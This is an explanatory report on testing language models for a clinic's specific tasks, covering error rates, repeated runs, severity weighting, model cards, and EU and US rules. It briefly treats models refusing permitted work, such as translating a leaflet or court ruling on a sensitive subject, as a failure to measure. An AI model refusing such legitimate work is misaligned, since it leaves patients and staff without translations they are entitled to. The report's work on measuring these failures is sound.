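For rare critical errors, the judge is better used to pick out leaflets for human review than to measure the error rate. If five of 1,000 leaflets contain a critical error, the same judge would flag about four of them along with 50 good ones. A translator could read those 54 leaflets and a random sample of the ones the judge passed. Without that human check, the clinic would see an error rate of 5.4% instead of the true 0.5%.

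### Why one run per leaflet is too few

A model may translate the same leaflet correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it gets a dose wrong in one run out of five, a test with a single run has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while a test with six runs has a 26% chance.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters for current models. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of n answers are right, the chance that k answers drawn from them are all right is:

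pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This measure requires all k answers to be right, whereas pass@k requires only one. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its single-try score is 83%. If four of those six answers are picked at random, the chance that at least one is right is 100%, but the chance that all four are right is only 33%.

The strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, for 16 right answers in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this measure. Small differences between models also grew. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure.

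Most of the drop came from the variants, since the five best models still scored 94% to 98% when they had to answer a single question correctly four times. If their errors had been spread at random over questions and runs, only about 60% of families would have had all 16 answers correct. The real figure was higher because the errors were concentrated on particular questions, usually just one in each family that had a failure. The clinic should therefore vary the leaflet as well as repeat it, by changing the drug, the number of tablets or the order of the sentences, and by replacing "every other day" with "on alternate days".

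The 86% doesn't apply to leaflets, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and more than half of those questions involve images. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

Repeated runs can't replace a large sample of leaflets either. Suppose the error rate is 5%, and half of the variation in results comes from differences between leaflets and half from differences between runs. The 95% margins would be roughly:

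| Design | Translations to grade | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 leaflets, one run each | 200 | ±3.0 points |
| 200 leaflets, five runs each | 1,000 | ±2.3 points |
| 1,000 leaflets, one run each | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |

The clinic gets the best estimate of the overall rate by spreading its runs over as many leaflets as possible. It could then run a smaller set, perhaps 50 leaflets and their variants, six times each to measure how stable the translations are. An unstable model is a particular problem if staff assume that a leaflet is safe because a translator approved last week's version, but the clinic can remove that risk by saving the approved text.

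### How much should a critical error count?

Two models can swap places depending on how much weight the clinic gives to severity. Suppose a minor error counts as 1 and a critical error as 50:

| | Minor errors | Critical errors | All errors | Weighted score per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 0.1% | 4.1% | 4 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 9 |
| Model B | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 = 27 |

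Model B makes fewer errors but has three times the weighted error score. The two models would tie if a critical error counted as 5, the weight that MQM gives to a major error, and model B would score better with any lower weight. The choice of weight is a judgement about harm, so clinicians should make it before they know which model it favours.

Weighted scores are also unstable in small tests. In a test of 300 leaflets, a single critical error adds 17 points per 100 outputs, which is more than model A's whole score. It is safer to reject any model that exceeds the limit on critical errors and use weights only to choose among the rest.

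The same question arises when the clinic chooses one model for several tasks, because it does some tasks more often than others and catches a larger share of the errors in some. Suppose it produces 1,000 summaries and 200 leaflets a month, and that doctors catch 80% of the critical errors in the summaries but nobody catches any in the leaflets.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors in summaries | 1.0%, or 10 a month | 0.5%, or 5 a month |
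| Critical errors in leaflets | 0.2%, or 0.4 a month | 1.0%, or 2 a month |
| Total made | 10.4 | 7 |
| Total that nobody catches | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Model Y makes fewer critical errors, but more of them go uncaught. The clinic would do better to use Y for summaries and X for leaflets, which would leave 1.4 uncaught errors a month.

### Reporting the result and repeating the test

The report should give raw counts as well as percentages, since "0%" could mean none of 12 or none of 1,200. It should also name the model version, prompt, settings and languages, and say how the clinic chose the leaflets, how many times it ran each one and who did the grading. Fiedler recommends reporting a model judge's J for each model, with an interval. If a task uses prepared answers, someone also has to check them, since faulty ones distorted the database rankings.

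The results apply only to the application as the clinic tested it. The clinic would need to test again after changing the model, the prompt or the templates, because a newer version can be worse at some tasks. Yan describes how the software company Voiceflow used its own tests to catch a 10% drop in performance on the seemingly simple task of classifying what users wanted, when it moved from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the next. Providers can also change a hosted model without much notice, so the clinic could rerun a small set of leaflets every month even when it has changed nothing itself.

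### A sample profile for the clinic's four tasks

Every number in this profile is invented. The intervals are Wilson intervals, or 0 to 3/n where there were no failures. A result meets the limit only if its whole interval is below the limit.

| Task and failure | Found | Rate | 95% interval | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries:** critical omission | 9 of 400 | 2.3% | 1.2–4.2% | 5% | Use, with the doctor checking the record |
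| **Summaries:** critical unsupported statement | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 0.1–1.8% | 2% | Use, with the same check |
| **Translation, Portuguese:** critical error | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0–1.0% | 1% | Use |
| **Translation, Vietnamese:** critical error | 4 of 100 | 4.0% | 1.6–9.8% | 1% | Keep using professional translators |
| **Translation:** refusal of a leaflet on a sensitive subject | 3 of 60 | 5.0% | 1.7–13.7% | 15% | Use, with a translator as backup |
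| **Code:** wrong dose without an error message | 1 of 100 | 1.0% | 0.2–5.4% | 1% | Do not use without an independent check |
| **Code:** working but insecure program | 22 of 100 | 22% | 15–31% | 5% | Have a programmer review it |
| **Database:** wrong result that looks normal | 15 of 250 | 6.0% | 3.7–9.7% | 5% | Use for rough figures only |
| **Database:** forbidden data shown | 0 of 250 | 0% | 0–1.2% | 1% | Block it with database permissions |

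The limits differ because the errors have different consequences. The clinic tolerates more omissions in summaries than critical errors in leaflets because the doctor can open the record to check a summary. The last row fails even though the test found no leaks, because 250 questions are too few to show that the leak rate is below 1%.

### Cost, small samples and leaked items

The obvious objection is that tests with expert labels can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. The clinic's test is far smaller, but if a translator needs 15 minutes per leaflet, 300 leaflets still take 75 hours for one language.

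The clinic can spread out that work by having a translator review every leaflet for the first few months and record the corrections. This gives the clinic both safe translations and a test set. It can then reuse the original leaflets to test each new model, though someone still has to grade the new translations. For low-risk text such as appointment reminders, a much shorter test would be enough.

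Small samples are a more serious limitation, because a test of 30 leaflets can't show that the error rate is below 1%, whatever formula is used. Such a test can still rule out a bad model. If 10% of a model's leaflets contain a critical error, a test of 30 has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The Seattle hospital would have needed only a handful of Somali leaflets to reject its software, which made serious errors in 33 of 34. If a clinic issues too few leaflets in a language to test the model properly, it should keep a human reviewer for that language. Clinics that use the same model and prompt could also pool their leaflets.

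The third objection is that the model may have seen the test items during training. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images. A clinic has an advantage over public benchmarks because its own records should never have been online. Its templates may have been online, though, since many hospitals publish patient leaflets. The clinic can check for this by comparing the model's error rate on old templates with its error rate on leaflets that doctors wrote after the model's release.

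The clinic's own staff can spoil the test in a similar way. If they keep rewriting the prompt until the model passes on the same 300 leaflets, the final score will overstate how well it handles new ones. They need to set some leaflets aside while they work on the prompt and use them only once, at the end. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the clinic's contract should also stop the company from training on the leaflets, because otherwise the next version may have been trained on the test material.

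## Do developers, standards bodies and laws ask for results by task?

A clinic that cannot spare 75 hours of a translator's time for each language would rather use someone else's results. It can look first in the *system card* or *model card*, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. Developers organise these documents mostly by broad ability and kind of risk, so the clinic will find more about code than about summarisation, translation or database queries.

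### What the developers publish

Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), groups its benchmarks under reasoning, coding, agentic tool use, images and other media, multilingual performance and long inputs. Of the clinic's four tasks, only coding has its own heading.

A result for "multilingual performance" may not measure translation. The multilingual results in Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro came from two sets of questions in many languages, one on academic subjects and one on common sense. The long-input result came from a test of finding particular passages in a long conversation. A model could do well on all of these tests and still leave a warning out of a translated leaflet or an allergy out of a summary.

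Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, highlights coding, knowledge work and problem-solving as areas of progress. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has separate sections on coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering.

| The clinic's task | Nearest heading | What a good result there leaves open |
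|---|---|---|
| Summarising a record | Long inputs (Google), knowledge work (Anthropic) | Which important facts the summary omits |
| Translating instructions | Multilingual performance (Google) | Whether the dose is still right in Portuguese |
| Writing a dose calculator | Coding (both) | Whether a program that works is also secure |
| Querying the database | Coding (both), agentic tool use (Google) | Whether a plausible total answers the manager's question |

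The safety results are grouped by kind of risk, as in HELM Safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the newest Anthropic card chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card's chapters cover biological threats, cybersecurity, harmful requests and agent safety, and the agent safety chapter includes a section on prompt injection. Anthropic has come closest to reporting safety by task in its prompt injection results. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave these separately for coding, computer use and web browsing.

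In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Both results are useful, but the Swiss court would want to know how often the model refuses to translate a ruling about an assault, and an overall refusal rate doesn't separate those refusals from the others.

OpenAI expanded the passage on the limits of its alignment tests six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company now warns that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a clinic that treats a good score for one use as evidence about another.

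Anthropic divides its models by user. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Fable could therefore refuse a hospital laboratory's request that Mythos would answer, so the laboratory would need to know whether a published refusal rate describes Fable or Mythos.

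Even a perfect set of results by task would soon go out of date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists the cards for Google's last four Flash models with dates of 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. A clinic that began carefully testing the first model might still have been testing it when the fourth came out. The clinic can often keep using an older version for a while, but not indefinitely if another organisation hosts the model.

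### Guidance on choosing a test

Code may get so much emphasis partly because a machine can grade it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the EU, warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score instead of what they want to know. It advises them to justify any decision to automate and to check automatic scores against human verdicts on a representative sample.

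The network built its guidance on a NIST draft titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. In it, NIST puts defining the objective and selecting the benchmark before running the test and reporting the results. According to a summary in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, evaluators should state how they intend to use the results, and whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it.

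For the clinic, testing on 300 of its own leaflets would be close to a direct measurement, while a benchmark of translated exam questions would be a weak proxy. A developer following this advice could still publish the exam score, but would have to explain that it is weak evidence of how well the model translates discharge instructions.

The guidance is voluntary and unfinished. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The updates from NIST's AI centre in early December don't include a final version. The centre's newest draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers how much very capable AI systems increase what people can do. The January draft also concentrates on what models can do at all. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings to NIST on the reliability of agents, which is closer to what a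 clinic needs to know.

The international guidance is narrower than its title suggests. It covers existing automated tests, mainly of capability, and leaves out how to build a new test, interpret the results and test refusals, which is most of what the clinic has to do.

To measure what a model can do, an evaluator may adjust the prompt for each model until it performs well. But the clinic needs to know how a model will perform in use, so it should test with the prompt its nurses will use. The network recognises both aims and recommends grading outputs by the same rules in either case, with the purpose of the test determining whether every model gets the same prompt. A developer's score from a carefully tuned prompt may therefore be accurate but higher than the clinic should expect.

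NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework is also still a draft. Comments on it closed on 6 October, according to ANSI (2026), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. A third draft document could eventually affect system cards. NIST has proposed templates for public documents about datasets and models, with comments open until 16 September, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. A template with a row for each task, its material and its grader would make cards much easier to compare, but developers would not have to fill it in.

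### Singapore's pairs of deployers and testers

In 2025, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test generative AI applications already in use. The pilot matched 17 organisations deploying these applications with 16 specialist testing companies. One of the 17, Changi General Hospital, had an application that summarised medical reports.

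The organisers drew four lessons. The context determines which risks are worth testing. Hardly anyone has suitable test data ready, so the pairs had to create it. Testing only the final output can miss earlier faults, such as retrieving the wrong document. Model judges are useful, but someone has to design and check them carefully.

These lessons agree with the hospital and news studies, which also found that the application and the material can matter as much as the model. The lessons are weaker evidence than those studies because the deployers volunteered, the testers sell the kind of service the pilot was promoting, and the projects were too different to compare their error rates. The pilot did show that outside testers could work on real applications in banks and hospitals, where the difficulty is often getting access to the data.

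IMDA used this experience to write a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which is also voluntary. The draft it published for consultation in 2025 covered four risks: unsupported statements, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

The International Network refers evaluators to the kit for help choosing a metric that suits a business's aims. A company screening job applicants may care most about recall, so that it misses few strong candidates, or about precision, so that few weak ones get through. The clinic's manager faces the same choice with her list of patients overdue for an eye examination. Ten patients wrongly included would mean ten unnecessary phone calls, but if ten were left out, some of them might lose vision that treatment could have saved. No developer could set the limits on these errors for her,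 and she should allow far fewer missing patients than extra ones.

### The EU AI Act regulates the use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for models and for the systems people build with them. It defines a *general-purpose* model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer of such a model must tell companies that build on it which tasks the model is meant to perform, but does not have to give an error rate for each task.

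Developers of the most capable models must also test for *systemic risks*. The EU's voluntary code of practice names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code requires these tests to have external validity, meaning the results should hold under real conditions. The tests are not designed to catch failures such as a wrong dose in a Portuguese leaflet.

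The Act's accuracy duties apply to *high-risk systems*, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*. This is very nearly a use case, since the Act defines it as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, according to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and by what measure.

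The same task can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. Translating a restaurant menu is not high-risk. Systems that help officials examine asylum claims are on the Act's high-risk list, but a system that does only preparatory work can be exempt, and the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The reasoning is that preparatory work has little influence on the decision, but this is doubtful for translation. An official who cannot read the applicant's language would struggle to notice a wrong date, as the clinic's nurse would with a wrong dose, and inconsistent dates can count against an applicant.

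The duties also start at different times:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Documentation and systemic-risk duties for new general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses | Originally 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 under the postponement |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | Originally 2 August 2027; 2 August 2028 under the postponement |

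In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the new dates in May 2026. On that timetable, the rules that would require accuracy figures for a particular use are at least a year away. The rules already in force cover individual tasks least.

### A US rule for machine translation

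American health regulation has a rule for one of the four tasks, translation. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. When providers that receive federal money use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

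Discharge instructions would normally require review under the rule. The clinic's invented profile permitted unreviewed Portuguese translations after a test of 300 leaflets found no critical errors. An American clinic covered by the rule could not skip review because of that result, since the rule makes no exception for low error rates.

A fixed requirement protects speakers of languages in which nobody has tested the software, and a small clinic can follow it without knowing statistics. But it treats Spanish and Somali alike, although the Seattle software was far less reliable in Somali. If review is slow or expensive, a clinic may hand over the English leaflet instead, and the patient may be worse off than with an imperfect translation.

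The rule took effect in July 2024. In March 2025 President Trump revoked an older executive order on services for people with limited English, and in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity. Neither step removed the requirement for human review of translations. The rule does not require the same review for a model's summary of a patient's record, where an omission can be just as dangerous.

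### Who should have to do the testing?

The best argument for putting the duty on developers is that it saves work. If 100 clinics each ran the 300-leaflet test in Portuguese, translators would spend 7,500 hours on it. A developer could run one larger test in a fraction of that time and publish the results. Developers are also the only ones who can retrain the model when a test finds a fault, and they know when they are about to release a new version.

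A small clinic can't learn much from its own checks. If 100 clinics each checked 30 leaflets and found no critical errors, together they would have shown that the critical error rate is below about 0.1%, provided they used the same model and prompt on similar leaflets. A developer or a large buyer is better placed to organise this than any one clinic. The US government is trying a version of this for its own purchases. NIST's AI centre has agreed to support the testing of models that federal agencies buy through a shared service.

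The main argument for making deployers do the testing is that they know how the model will be used. Anthropic or Google cannot know that a particular nurse reads no Portuguese, that local doctors write "FGC" for "fair general condition", or that software copies a summary into a referral without anyone reading it. A developer that had to test every use would either test a few convenient ones or forbid the rest in its terms. A developer also has a reason to pick tests its model does well on, while the clinic has to deal with any errors.

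The AI Act places most of the duties for high-risk systems on the *provider*, the company or person that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider may be a company selling a note-writing tool built on someone else's model. Such a company controls the prompt and can test the tool once for all its customers, so it makes sense to give it many of the duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system and monitor its performance.

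This works less well for a clinic that uses a general chatbot directly. If the purpose is high-risk, the clinic itself can become the provider and take on the testing that role requires. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give it technical information and help, but not if the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The clinic would then have the whole duty, despite being the least able to test the model.

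A more workable approach would divide the testing according to what each party can find out. Developers could publish error counts for common tasks, broken down by language and type of error, with the prompts and a sample of the graded outputs. A clinic could then rule out poor models and see which errors to look for. The clinic, or the company that built its application, would then test the model on the clinic's own material and decide how many errors it can accept. Neither NIST's drafts nor the EU's duties on general-purpose models require developers to publish these counts.
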